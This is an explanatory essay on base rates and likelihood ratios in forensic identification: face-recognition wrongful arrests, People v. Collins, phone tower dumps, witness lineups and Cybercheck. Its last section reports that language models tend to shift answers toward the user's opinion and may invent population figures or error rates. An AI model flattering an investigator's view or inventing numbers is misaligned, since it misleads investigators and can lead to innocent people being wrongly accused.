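In the experiment with artificial faces, false positives were generally most common for Black women and least common for white men. As image quality fell, this gap narrowed, but the gap in missed matches grew. IDEMIA reports a top-tier result for fairness in false positives, so the choice of algorithm may matter a good deal. An analyst needs the error rate of the system used, for the demographic group of the person in the probe image.

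### The "93% match" to Robert Dillon

In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges that October, and he is now suing the city and several officers. The details below are allegations from his amended complaint.

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer later used a phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The pictures were low in resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned to one side. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently used them for a face search. The investigator's notes say the sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". He did not say how many candidates the search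 had returned or how they had scored.

The investigator put the 93% in his application for an arrest warrant. He left out several things he knew:

- The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- A search of licence-plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles found neither of them anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
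- Dillon had denied ever visiting Jacksonville Beach and had described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

The 93% was a similarity score, but even if it had been the probability that Dillon was the man, the other evidence should have reduced it sharply. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the restaurant's regular customers lives more than 300 miles away, compared with a third of the people in a statewide gallery. Dillon's address then has a likelihood ratio of 0.003, which cuts 93% to about 4%. If he were guilty, the readers might have had a 50% chance of recording one of his vehicles, so the lack of a record halves the odds, leaving about 2%. If we start instead from the 4% in the earlier example, the same evidence leaves about 1 chance in 15,000. The inputs are guesses, but the address would still matter greatly if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

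The manager picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Her choice was much weaker evidence than an independent identification would have been, because the software had selected Dillon for looking like the man in the footage. The investigator could have looked for footage of the regular customer's earlier visits, or records of the mobile order the man seems to have placed. He could also have checked the footage for the scar. Grother notes that people may do better than software at ruling someone out, by finding a small feature present in one image and absent from the other.

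Jacksonville Beach police have responded that the state attorney's office decides whether to issue a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant reported the 93%, has said he would reject a face recognition hit as probable cause.

### Robert Williams and Angela Lipps

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit, and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search of 49 million photographs had returned 243 candidates, and an analyst chose the ninth. If higher scores indicated likelier matches, the eight people ranked above Williams were each at least as likely as he was to be the thief. Assuming the top nine photographs showed different people, and without other evidence to single him out, the probability that he was the thief was at most 1 in 9, or 11%. It was probably far lower, because the other 234 candidates and everyone outside the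 database could also have been the thief.

A gallery that covers a large area contains more lookalikes, and most of them live too far away to be likely culprits. Police can account for this with little effort by checking a candidate's address before doing anything else. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in a case from Fargo, North Dakota, although she lived in Tennessee. The ACLU lists several similar cases. Randal Reid had never been to Louisiana, where police obtained a warrant for him, and Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail after a search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

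### Why 15 wrongful arrests give no error rate

According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), Dillon is one of 15 people in the United States whom police are known to have wrongly arrested because of a face recognition match. Defenders of the technology could point out that 15 is tiny compared with the number of searches police run. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the original complaint in his case, alleges that a single Florida system handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year.

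But dividing 15 by the number of searches would not give the risk that a match is wrong, because many searches lead to no arrest, and police may drop a false candidate before anyone outside the department hears about it. Someone deciding whether to trust a match needs to know what share of the people arrested after a match were innocent, and nobody has published the number of arrests nationwide that followed a match.

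We also don't know how many wrongful arrests there have been beyond the 15 known cases. Some people may never learn that face recognition led police to them, and cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. If police made 10,000 arrests after face matches and the 15 known wrongful arrests were the only ones, the error rate would be 0.15%. If they made 3,000 such arrests and only 1 wrongful arrest in 20 became public, the rate would be 10%.

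The 15 cases do show how these mistakes happen. In more than half of them, a witness picked the software's false match from a set of photographs. The arrests took place in at least ten states, so the problem is not limited to one police department.

Large numbers of searches can also expose innocent people to repeated risk. If each search had a one-in-a-million chance of returning a particular innocent person, that person would have about a 9% chance of appearing on at least one candidate list in a year with 96,000 searches. Dillon says in his complaint that a sheriff's deputy had also used a face search to identify him as a suspect in another case, a bar fight in April 2023.

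### Live cameras and solved cases

Police forces that check passers-by against a watchlist with live cameras publish better figures, because they can count the faces scanned as well as the alerts. The Metropolitan Police's annual report on live facial recognition in London for September 2024 to September 2025 gives about 3.1 million faces scanned, just over 2,000 alerts, 10 false alerts and 962 arrests. About 1 passer-by in 310,000 set off a false alert. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs a different figure, the share of alerts that pick out the wrong person, which was about 1 in 200.

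Older results were far worse. South Wales Police reported 2,470 alerts from its cameras around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and 2,297 of them (93%) were wrong. The force partly blamed poor-quality images from other agencies.

The London figures do not apply to searches like the one that produced Dillon's name. Police in London choose where to put the cameras, and compare faces with thousands of people rather than millions. The system also raises an alert only when the similarity score reaches a threshold, and an officer can check the alert by talking to the person. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which is consistent with the differences between groups in laboratory tests, although ten cases are too few to measure the size of the gap. The published figures can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed.

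There is less evidence that searches of stored photographs solve crimes. The New York Police Department has reported that its face recognition unit received 9,850 requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including some in 68 murder cases. So about a quarter of requests produced a lead, often in serious cases where police may have had little other evidence. But the department counted possible matches, not people whom other evidence later confirmed as culprits. If 90% of the leads were right, the searches identified about 2,260 people correctly and 250 wrongly. If 40% were right, they pointed to about 1,500 innocent people. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, the department would have to record what happened after each lead, including whether detectives would have found the same person without it.

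## Combining several coincidences without counting them twice

A weak match can become part of a strong case when other evidence points to the same person. Multiplying the likelihood ratios shows how strong the case is, but only if each piece of evidence adds information that the earlier pieces did not include. Otherwise the product can be thousands of times too large.

### The rule for multiplying

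For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the rule is:

likelihood ratio of A and B together = likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B, given A

In symbols, with C again standing for "this person is the culprit":

P(A and B | C) / P(A and B | not C) = [P(A | C) / P(A | not C)] × [P(B | A and C) / P(B | A and not C)]

People get the last term wrong. It is the share of innocent people who fit B among those who already fit A, which can be far higher than the share in the whole population. Suppose a robber wore a football club's shirt and scarf. On that day 1 person in 100 wears the shirt and 1 in 100 wears the scarf, but half of those in the shirt also have the scarf. The chance that an innocent person has both is therefore 1 in 200, but multiplying the two separate figures gives 1 in 10,000. Among 100,000 innocent people, we should expect 500 matches rather than 10.

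If A and B are independent, knowing that someone fits A does not change the chance of B, so their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. Balding (2010), in *Interpretation of DNA Evidence*, combines a DNA match with the rest of a case by assuming that the DNA is independent of the other evidence, given who the culprit is. Assuming independence given only that the suspect is innocent is not enough, because the real culprit might be the suspect's brother, who is more likely than a stranger both to look like the suspect and to share his DNA profile. A witness's recognition and a DNA match could then both be wrong for the same reason. Balding avoids this problem by calculating a separate term for each possible culprit, including brothers.

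### The couple in the yellow car

The best-known failure to follow the rule is in the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968). In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with blonde hair, which one of them said was in a ponytail. He saw her get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description. At their trial, the prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to explain how to multiply probabilities, then supplied the probabilities himself. Balding lists them:

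| Trait | Prosecutor's figure |
|---|---|
| The car is yellow | 1 in 10 |
| The woman's hair is blonde | 1 in 3 |
| The woman's hair is in a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| The man has a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| The man is Black and has a beard | 1 in 10 |
| The couple in the car are of different races | 1 in 1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and told the jury the real chance was "something like one in a billion". The jury convicted both defendants, and Malcolm appealed.

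The court reversed his conviction. It found no evidence for any of the six figures, and the instructor had said that he could not give a probability even for the yellow car. No one had shown that the traits were independent, either. The court pointed out that most men with beards probably also have moustaches. If 9 in 10 do, the factor for the moustache should be 9/10 instead of 1/4, and the product becomes 1 in 3.3 million. The last row may also overlap with the others. If "1 in 10" means that a tenth of all men are Black and bearded, the prosecutor had already counted the man's race before he multiplied by the figure for interracial couples.

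The prosecutor also multiplied probabilities only for the traits that fitted. Both witnesses said the woman wore dark clothes, but the defence had evidence that Janet wore light ones that day. Suppose witnesses would mistake light clothes for dark 20% of the time, and would describe an unrelated woman's clothes as dark half the time. The clothing evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and should have cut the odds that Janet was the woman they saw by more than half.

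Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million had been correct, it would not have been the chance that the couple were innocent. The court calculated that if about 12 million couples could have been at the scene, there was a 41% chance that at least one other couple fitted the description. That is too low, because the court assumed only that at least one couple somewhere fitted it. If the witnesses were right, the robbers fitted it, and we should expect one more matching couple on average among the other 12 million. The chance of at least one more is therefore 63%. If all the couples were equally likely to be guilty before the description was considered, the probability that the Collinses did it would be 50%, or 22% after correcting for the moustache.

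There was other evidence. Janet worked in the same part of the city, and her employer testified that Malcolm had collected her in a light yellow car at about 11:30 that morning, roughly when the robbery took place. The time and place add to the case against them, but the colour of the car doesn't, because it was already in the table.

### Searches for any sufficient set of coincidences

The traits in *Collins* at least came from witnesses. A system that searches large amounts of data may instead flag anyone with enough suspicious features, whichever features those are. Pollanen has a useful model of this, despite the problems discussed earlier with Pollanen's treatment of the DNA dispute.

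In his example, a system checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. If someone named 15 attributes in advance, an innocent person's chance of matching all of them would be 0.005^15, or about 1 in 30 decillion (a decillion is a 1 followed by 33 zeros), so in practice nobody would match them all by coincidence.

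But there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000, and any of them will do. The average innocent person matches 5 attributes, and the number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of 15 or more is:

P(15 or more) = 1 − e⁻⁵ × (5⁰/0! + 5¹/1! + … + 5¹⁴/14!) ≈ 0.000226

A city of a million innocent people would therefore produce about 226 false flags. If the city also contained one culprit, whom the system was certain to flag, each flagged person would have a 0.4% chance of being the culprit. The flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4,400, which is useful for narrowing a search. An analyst who looked at one person's 15 matches and multiplied their likelihood ratios would report a figure about 10³¹ times larger.

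Pollanen argues that stricter thresholds cannot save such systems as they collect more data. The same formula shows how far this is true:

| Attributes checked | False flags per million, any 15 | False flags per million, any 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 226 | 0.3 |
| 2,000 | about 83,000 | about 3,500 |

With 1,000 attributes, a threshold of 20 works very well, provided the culprit would still reach it. Doubling the data without changing the threshold undoes the improvement, so someone has to recalculate the threshold whenever the system gains new data.

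Pollanen invented these parameters and did not test the model on a working surveillance system. The model also assumes that attributes are independent, which real attributes rarely are. Correlation leaves the average number of matches at 5 but makes very high counts more common. Suppose the 1,000 attributes come in 200 groups of five that always match together, such as five shops in one shopping centre. Someone then needs only three matching groups to reach 15 matches, and the number of false flags rises from 226 to about 80,000.

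Real data show a milder effect. Pollanen took census records for 30,162 people and counted how many of 15 ordinary characteristics each person had, such as being self-employed or working long hours. If the characteristics were independent, 3.7% of people would be expected to have six or more, but 5.9% did. The independence assumption slightly overestimated the share with eight or more.

People also have more coincidental matches when the system holds more data about them. In another of Pollanen's examples, a system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least three. Residents of one neighbourhood have a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and residents of a more heavily watched neighbourhood have a 2% chance. With 100,000 innocent people in each, the first neighbourhood produces about 1,400 false flags and the second about 32,300, so a fourfold difference in the chance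 of each match leads to a more than twentyfold difference in false flags.

An investigator who goes through one suspect's life looking for anything odd is running the same kind of search by hand. If he checks 1,000 details, each with a 0.5% chance of looking suspicious, he should expect to find five suspicious ones even if the suspect is innocent. A reader can't judge how strong those five are as evidence without knowing that he also checked 995 others that didn't look suspicious.

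### One phone near several crimes

Police investigating a series of crimes can look for a phone that was near more than one of them. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Jerron Perry* (2022) describes such a search. In September and October 2018, someone robbed six stores in and around Boston, and a store clerk died during a seventh robbery attempt. Police thought one man was responsible for all seven crimes, sometimes with a getaway driver. They obtained tower dumps for each crime, containing more than 50,000 phone numbers in total, and looked for any number that appeared in at least two.

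Perry's number appeared in two of the dumps, for the killing on 6 October and a robbery on 31 October. Around the time of the killing, his phone had been in contact with a second phone that police believed belonged to the driver. That second phone's number appeared in three of the dumps.

Suppose that 2 million phones could have appeared in the dumps, that each dump listed about 7,100 of them, and that their owners moved independently. About 530 phones would appear in at least two dumps by coincidence, but only about three would appear in at least three. A second appearance is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds, while a third adds a great deal of weight.

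The dumps in which a phone does not appear also matter. If the robber had a 30% chance of appearing in each dump and an innocent phone had a 0.36% chance, each appearance has a likelihood ratio of 84 and each absence has one of 0.7. Two appearances and five absences give a combined ratio of about 1,200. With 2 million phones and no other evidence, the chance that the phone is the robber's is then 0.06%. Three appearances and four absences would raise it to about 7%.

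The contact between the two phones is additional evidence, but an analyst cannot multiply the probabilities of their records as if the phones belonged to strangers. People who know each other spend time in the same places. Also, the dumps in *Perry* listed a phone only when it was used, such as for a call or text, so a single call between two phones in the same area could put both on the list. The driver's third appearance, on 22 September, did not depend on Perry's phone in this way. However, it came from the first of two warrants, and the court suppressed that warrant's evidence because police had not shown probable cause.

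Even three appearances near crime scenes can be weak evidence if they fit a person's routine journey. Suppose someone commits three burglaries beside the same main road, each at eight o'clock on a weekday morning, and a million people could be responsible. One in 500 of them drives along the road at that hour on 80% of weekdays. Each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being there on any given morning.

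| | Innocent phones expected |
|---|---|
| Near the first burglary | about 2,600 |
| Near all three, if appearances were independent | 0.02 |
| Near all three, allowing for commuters | about 1,000 |

If the culprit's phone is certain to be near each burglary, a phone's appearance near the first has a likelihood ratio of 385. But about half of the innocent phones near the first burglary are also near the second, because most of their owners are commuters, so the second appearance multiplies the ratio by only about 2. The third multiplies it by 1.25. The combined ratio is about 980, whereas treating the appearances as independent would give 385 × 385 × 385, or about 57 million.

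What the police know about the phone's owner can raise or lower the likelihood ratio. The three appearances together have a ratio of only about 2 if the owner is a known commuter, but the same calculation gives a billion if the owner is known never to use the road. A billion is too high to quote, because the chance of some unknown explanation, such as a new delivery job or a borrowed phone, is much greater than one in a billion. The evidence would still be very strong. Such evidence is strongest when the crimes are far apart, happen at different hours, and don't lie along a route someone would travel on an ordinary day.

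Police can check for a routine by looking at where the phone was on days without a crime. They need records from a long period, because a person's movements on consecutive days are often similar, so each extra day adds little information. Pollanen estimates, using a method he describes as an approximation, that if a person's habits persist for about 30 days, a year of daily observations has only as much information as about six independent ones.

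A better approach is to measure how often real people's movements coincide, which takes shared routes into account. Bosma, Dalm and colleagues did this for a related question, whether the same person was using two phones, in *Establishing phone-pair co-usage by comparing mobility patterns* (2021). They compared when and where pairs of phones registered with cell towers, scored each pair, and converted the score into a likelihood ratio. The same approach could work for crime scenes, using the phones of people known to be innocent for comparison.

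### Witnesses who choose the search's look-alike

After a face search, police may show a witness a photo lineup that includes the man the software found. If the witness picks him, the confirmation may be less independent than it looks because, as with Robert Dillon, the witness may be responding to the same resemblance that produced the software match.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured the effect with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. They used police booking photographs of Black men and chose eight men to play the culprit. For each culprit, they removed his photographs from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images and then searched the galleries for his face, so the top-ranked face was always an innocent look-alike.

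To learn a culprit's face, a student studied one photograph of him and then sorted eight others into those that showed him and those that did not. After a minute's break, the student saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each was the culprit. Five were fillers, meaning photographs of people known to be innocent. The sixth was either the culprit or one of the look-alikes. Each student did this for six culprits, and the results cover 622 lineups:

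| Student's choice | Culprit in lineup | Look-alike from 500 | Look-alike from 5,000 | Look-alike from 24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect (culprit or look-alike) | 54.9% | 8.2% | 8.7% | 20.2% |
| A filler | 14.7% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 42.3% |
| Nobody | 30.4% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 37.5% |

Dividing the first figure in the top row by each of the others gives the likelihood ratio of a witness's choice when a face search has already picked the suspect. The ratio is 6.7 for the smallest gallery, 6.3 for the middle one and 2.7 for the largest. Suppose a candidate found by a face search has a 4% chance of being the culprit, as in the earlier example with 10 million faces. If a witness then chooses him from a lineup, a ratio of 6.7 raises that chance to 22%, but a ratio of 2.7 raises it only to 10%.

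An innocent suspect whom police found in some other way might look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. In the lineups with a look-alike from the smallest gallery, students chose each filler 6.4% of the time on average. If they chose an innocent suspect at that rate, the likelihood ratio of choosing the suspect would be about 8.5. The same choice by the same witness can therefore have three times the evidential weight when the suspect did not come from a large face search.

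When the look-alike came from the largest gallery, a student choosing nobody was only weak evidence that he was innocent. Students chose nobody in 37.5% of the lineups with the look-alike and 30.4% of the lineups with the real culprit, a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for guilt. Choosing a filler was stronger evidence of innocence, with a ratio of about 0.35.

These numbers are rough. The 20.2% is 21 choices in 104 lineups. If the lineups were all independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1.8 to 4.1 for the 2.7 and about 4 to 11 for the 6.7. The true uncertainty is larger because each student saw six lineups and there were only eight culprits. One group of students saw the lineups with the real culprit and another saw those with look-alikes from the largest gallery, and the researchers replaced two of the culprits between the groups. The largest gallery also came from a later version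 of the photograph collection.

The students had studied clear photographs for up to five minutes, while a real witness may have been under stress and seen a stranger for only a few seconds. Poorer memory would probably reduce correct choices, but we can't tell from this experiment how it would affect the likelihood ratio. Also, no one reviewed the search results before the look-alike went into the lineup, although police normally should.

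Police galleries are also far larger, with 49 million photographs in Robert Williams's case. Argueta and colleagues expect the problem to be worse at that size, because the best look-alike in a larger gallery tends to look more like the culprit. That is plausible, but errors did not rise steadily across their three galleries. Students chose look-alikes from the galleries of 500 and 5,000 about equally often, and nearly all of the increase came with the largest gallery.

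The paper also concludes that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a ten-point confidence scale, students who chose someone averaged 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 for the three galleries, from smallest to largest. The largest differed significantly from the middle one but not from the smallest, and the averages include students who chose a filler. Those who chose someone when the real culprit was present averaged 7.5, so confidence was somewhat informative.

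A witness's identification adds more when it rests on something the software could not use, such as the culprit's voice, height or way of walking. Police can also avoid some of the double counting by finding other evidence before they hold a lineup, as Indiana now requires after a face recognition match.

### Reviewers who know what the search found

An expert or investigator who checks a match can also repeat the search's conclusion instead of testing it. This can result from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, or confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in line with what one already believes. In the experiments described earlier, random confidence scores and shuffled rankings swayed people's judgements of faces and fingerprints. Those scores and rankings contained no information about who the culprit was, so any agreement they produced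 was worthless as evidence.

Suppose a reviewer who sees only the photographs accepts the culprit 70% of the time and an innocent look-alike 10% of the time. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 7. If she also sees a high score, she might accept the culprit 80% of the time and the look-alike 40%. She would miss fewer culprits, but her agreement would have a likelihood ratio of only 2. A detective who still counted it as 7 would be giving the software's score extra weight through the reviewer.

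Background information, such as a suspect's criminal record, can enter a case twice in the same way. Suppose a man's record has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the reviewer picks him only because of that record. If a detective treats the reviewer's choice as separate evidence, also worth 10, and then counts the record as well, he will get a combined likelihood ratio of 100 when the correct figure is 10.

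The police who took Jorge Molina's white Honda as confirmation of the location data may have made a similar mistake, though neither of the earlier experiments tested detectives.

An unbiased reviewer can still make the same mistakes as the software, because both judge how alike two faces are. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Eden Clothier and others in which newer, more accurate software made the reviewers' task harder. Its candidate lists contained more convincing look-alikes, so reviewers were less likely to choose the right person when he was on the list and less likely to reject the list when he was not. In a 2018 study by Rebecca Heyer and colleagues, longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct choices.

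A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary pairs of photographs therefore overstates the value of her agreement after a search. To measure that value, a police department could test her on candidate lists that the same software produces from a gallery of similar size, some with the culprit and some without. She should see the candidates in random order, without their scores or criminal records, and write down her conclusion before she learns what else the investigation has found.

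## Can AI assistants handle base rates?

To weigh a match, an AI assistant must calculate the answer when it has all the numbers, notice when the base rate is missing, find a suitable one, and keep to its answer when the investigator already favours a suspect. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can usually do the calculation, but they tend to shift their answers towards the user's opinion. Researchers have barely tested whether these models notice a missing base rate or find a suitable one, which an investigator needs them to do after a database search.

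### Flagging emails and chat logs

*Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people who examine phones and computers for evidence have become interested in using language models to analyse material, write documentation and support decisions. It describes a civil case in which a model flagged certain emails as "suspicious" before trial. The legal team could not explain why the model had flagged them, so the evidence was excluded.

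Even with an explanation, the label would have meant little without a base rate. Suppose 10 of 100,000 emails matter to a case, and a model flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will flag 9 emails that matter and about 1,000 that don't, so each flagged email has less than a 1% chance of mattering.

In a pilot study that the same paper mentions, an assistant kept giving non-English chat logs a low priority, and investigators were late to read relevant messages in Arabic. If they had stopped at the first plausible suspect, they would in effect have searched only the people who wrote in English.

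### Cybercheck's accuracy figures

Global Intelligence, the Canadian company that makes Cybercheck, told police that the system could work out where a person had been, even years earlier, from public online data alone. The system supposedly assembled a "cyber profile" from someone's email addresses, phone numbers and online accounts, then found the wireless networks that the profile had contacted. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) reports that the company charged as little as $309 a case. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified in 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches.

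In August 2020 two men in Akron, Ohio, shot at people getting out of a car and killed a 20-month-old boy inside it. Police came to suspect Phillip Mendoza, but warrants to Sprint and Google produced nothing that placed him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed his profile there with "93.13 percent accuracy."

The most generous reading of that figure is that Cybercheck gives the right answer 93.13% of the time, whether or not the person was there. Its report would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9313 ÷ 0.0687, or about 13.6, and the probability that Mendoza was there would depend on the other evidence:

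| Probability that he was there, before the report | After the report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% |

So 93% is the right answer only for someone who already thought there was a 50% chance he was there. If police had run the system on 100,000 people who were all somewhere else, it would have placed about 6,900 of them at the scene.

The figure might also have been something else, such as the system's confidence that an email address belonged to Mendoza. Nobody can check, because Cybercheck, according to Mosher's testimony, does not record how it calculates its accuracy figures or where it finds its data.

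Mendoza's lawyer noticed that the report was for the wrong day. A police employee had apparently entered 20 August instead of 2 August. Cybercheck later produced a report with the correct date that was otherwise identical, including the networks, the time of day and the 93.13%. If the system would have placed Mendoza there whatever date police entered, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is worthless as evidence. The company stood by both reports and told Wired that it is "not uncommon" for a profile to appear at the same place on different dates. But this would also weaken the evidence, as Zachary McCoy's regular bike rides did. If Mendoza was there at that hour one day in five, the likelihood ratio could be at most 5.

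Prosecutors dropped the report two days before a hearing on its reliability, and Mendoza later pleaded guilty. His plea doesn't show that Cybercheck works, because a system that always placed the police's existing suspect at the scene would also be right whenever the police were.

Mosher also testified that in 2,900 searches since January 2021, only one person had turned out not to be at the location Cybercheck gave. If the system's reports were typically 93.13% accurate, as its own figures indicated, about 200 of the 2,900 should have been wrong, or about 80 at the 97.25% claimed for it in a Texas murder case. Either the accuracy figures were badly calibrated or the company missed most of its errors. Someone could count the errors properly only by knowing where each person really was, and police were often using the searches to find that out.

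Several agencies found apparent errors in Cybercheck's reports. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation asked an email provider about an address that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect, and learned that the address had never existed. In Colorado, detectives visited a home where Cybercheck had reported a particular router, and a resident of more than 20 years said there had never been one by that name. Cybercheck also had apparent successes. Police in Aurora, Colorado, found it helpful in two of five cases, and a report to an Illinois sergeant placed an abducted girl and her mother in Oregon, where they turned out to have been living. These anecdotes can't establish an error rate, but they make a rate of one in 2,900 very hard to believe.

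### What the courts decided about Cybercheck

Ohio's appeals court ruled on Cybercheck evidence three times in 2024 without deciding whether the system works. In *State v. Black* (2024), the court upheld Adarus Black's conviction for a drive-by murder. Mosher had testified that Black's profile and the driver's were together near the scene at the time of the shooting. The court assumed, without deciding, that Mosher's testimony was improper, but found that Black had not shown it changed the outcome. Witnesses had seen Black leave a party with the driver shortly before the shooting, and Black then spent 19 months on the run.

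The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*, citing Business Insider, reports that jurors said they would not have convicted the defendant without Mosher and the Cybercheck report. If so, the Cybercheck report influenced the jury far more than the appeals court thought.

In the other two cases, trial judges had excluded Cybercheck because the defence could not examine its software or data, and the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed them on procedural grounds. *State v. Carr* (2024) held that exclusion was too severe a penalty when the judge had given prosecutors only 48 hours to produce the material. In *State v. Rankin* (2024), the court reversed because the trial judge had used Google to try to reproduce the results, and judges may not investigate the facts themselves. Rankin's lawyers had asked for the data behind the report's "accuracy and strength values", which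 is needed to work out a likelihood ratio.

By the time of Wired's investigation, only one court, in the Texas case, had begun a full hearing on the system's reliability. According to Cybercheck, the suspect's profile in that case had contacted a printer near the crime scene. Nobody could find the printer, and the prosecutor withdrew the report halfway through the hearing.

### Calculating when all the numbers are there

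Cybercheck's makers never gave users enough information to do a calculation. Researchers who test language models usually give the models enough, and some of the results are good. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports five experiments with more than 5,000 trials on two older models, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

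In one experiment, researchers told two AI models about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of them had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers used these answers to calculate what the model's second estimate should have been. Over 420 sessions with each model, both came close to the correct answer, as 294 people had in an earlier study.

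But this was a weak test of whether the models use base rates. In at least 99% of sessions, they said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Given that estimate, whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor. The correct answer is then 100% whatever the base rate, so even a model that ignored the base rate completely would have got it right.

The models' answers didn't always match their own figures, either. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions when the researchers asked for the percentages first, but its median answer was 95% when they asked for the initial estimate first. In a similar experiment about a pilot and a flight attendant, GPT-4o's figures implied an answer of 100% in 99% of sessions, but about a quarter of its answers were below 95%.

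Other studies are less encouraging. A paper on model bias by Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, described below, cites work by Qiu and others in which models departed from Bayes' rule more than people did. *DIAG* (2026), which is about training small models on their own mistakes, gives an example of base-rate neglect. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's products and has a 5% defect rate, while machine B makes 40% and has a 3% defect rate. When asked for the probability that a defective product came from A, a small model used only the defect rates and answered 5/8. The correct answer is 5/7. The model then checked its work by confirming that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, which could not reveal that it had ignored the base rates.

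That error changed the answer only from 71% to 62.5%. If A made just 1% of the products, the same error would still give 62.5%, but the correct answer would be 1.7%. Database searches are more like the second case, because each person starts with a very low probability.

Test labels can also mislead. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) labels one question "base rate neglect", but it is the Linda problem, which asks whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The first must be at least as likely because it includes the second, so the question can be answered without a base rate.

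Current models probably have little trouble with the arithmetic. Vitali and Banaji note that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and applying Bayes' rule when all the numbers are supplied is far easier.

### Judging someone else's use of a base rate

An assistant may also have to check an analyst's reasoning, and Vitali and Banaji found that both models gave very harsh ratings in a similar task. After the pilot question and some unrelated tasks, each model read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. "Person X" then said that the man was more likely to be a doctor than the woman. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings had been 3 to 4, compared with 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Claude rated the statement's fairness 1 in all 840 sessions.

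The researchers call this hypocrisy because the models had just used similar base rates. But if nurses never perform surgery, as the models had answered in the earlier experiment, both people must be doctors, so Person X is wrong and the models correctly labeled the statement inaccurate.

A supplementary experiment is more convincing. Person X made the same kind of statement about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, based on actions such as carving a pig or pouring concrete. People who are not butchers do carve pigs, so the base rate should affect the answer. Both models strongly condemned Person X for all three statements. People were milder, and did not significantly condemn the statement about construction workers.

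There are good reasons to stop police from treating people as suspects because of their sex or race, but an assistant that objects to such reasoning might also reject a correct calculation because it mentions a group. These experiments didn't involve criminal cases, so we don't know whether an assistant would object to an analyst counting the men who live near a crime scene.

### Noticing and finding a missing base rate

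After a real search, an investigator may give the assistant a match and a score but say nothing about the pool of possible culprits. A good assistant would then say it cannot give a probability of guilt without knowing the size of that pool. The hospital and factory problems don't test this, because they either include the base rate or require the model to provide it.

The closest test measures whether models look at available evidence before they act. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) offered four models an optional report before a decision. Claude Opus 4.8 read it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 69% and the older o3 48%. This is easier than noticing a missing base rate, because the models had been offered the report. An investigator who asks "How strong is this match?" gives no such hint, and the number needed to answer may not be in the case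 file.

Finding a suitable base rate is harder still, because it takes judgement about who could have committed the crime. When Vitali and Banaji asked for a starting probability that the man was the doctor, Claude's median answer was about 67% and GPT-4o's was 73%. That difference hardly matters, but two reasonable estimates of the number of possible culprits can differ by a factor of ten or more. A model may also output an invented population figure or error rate, which looks like a real one. It should therefore give the source of each number and show how the answer changes across a plausible range.

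*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, in July and August 2026. The questions were about scientific evidence, so the models did not have to decide who could have committed a crime.

### When the investigator already favours a suspect

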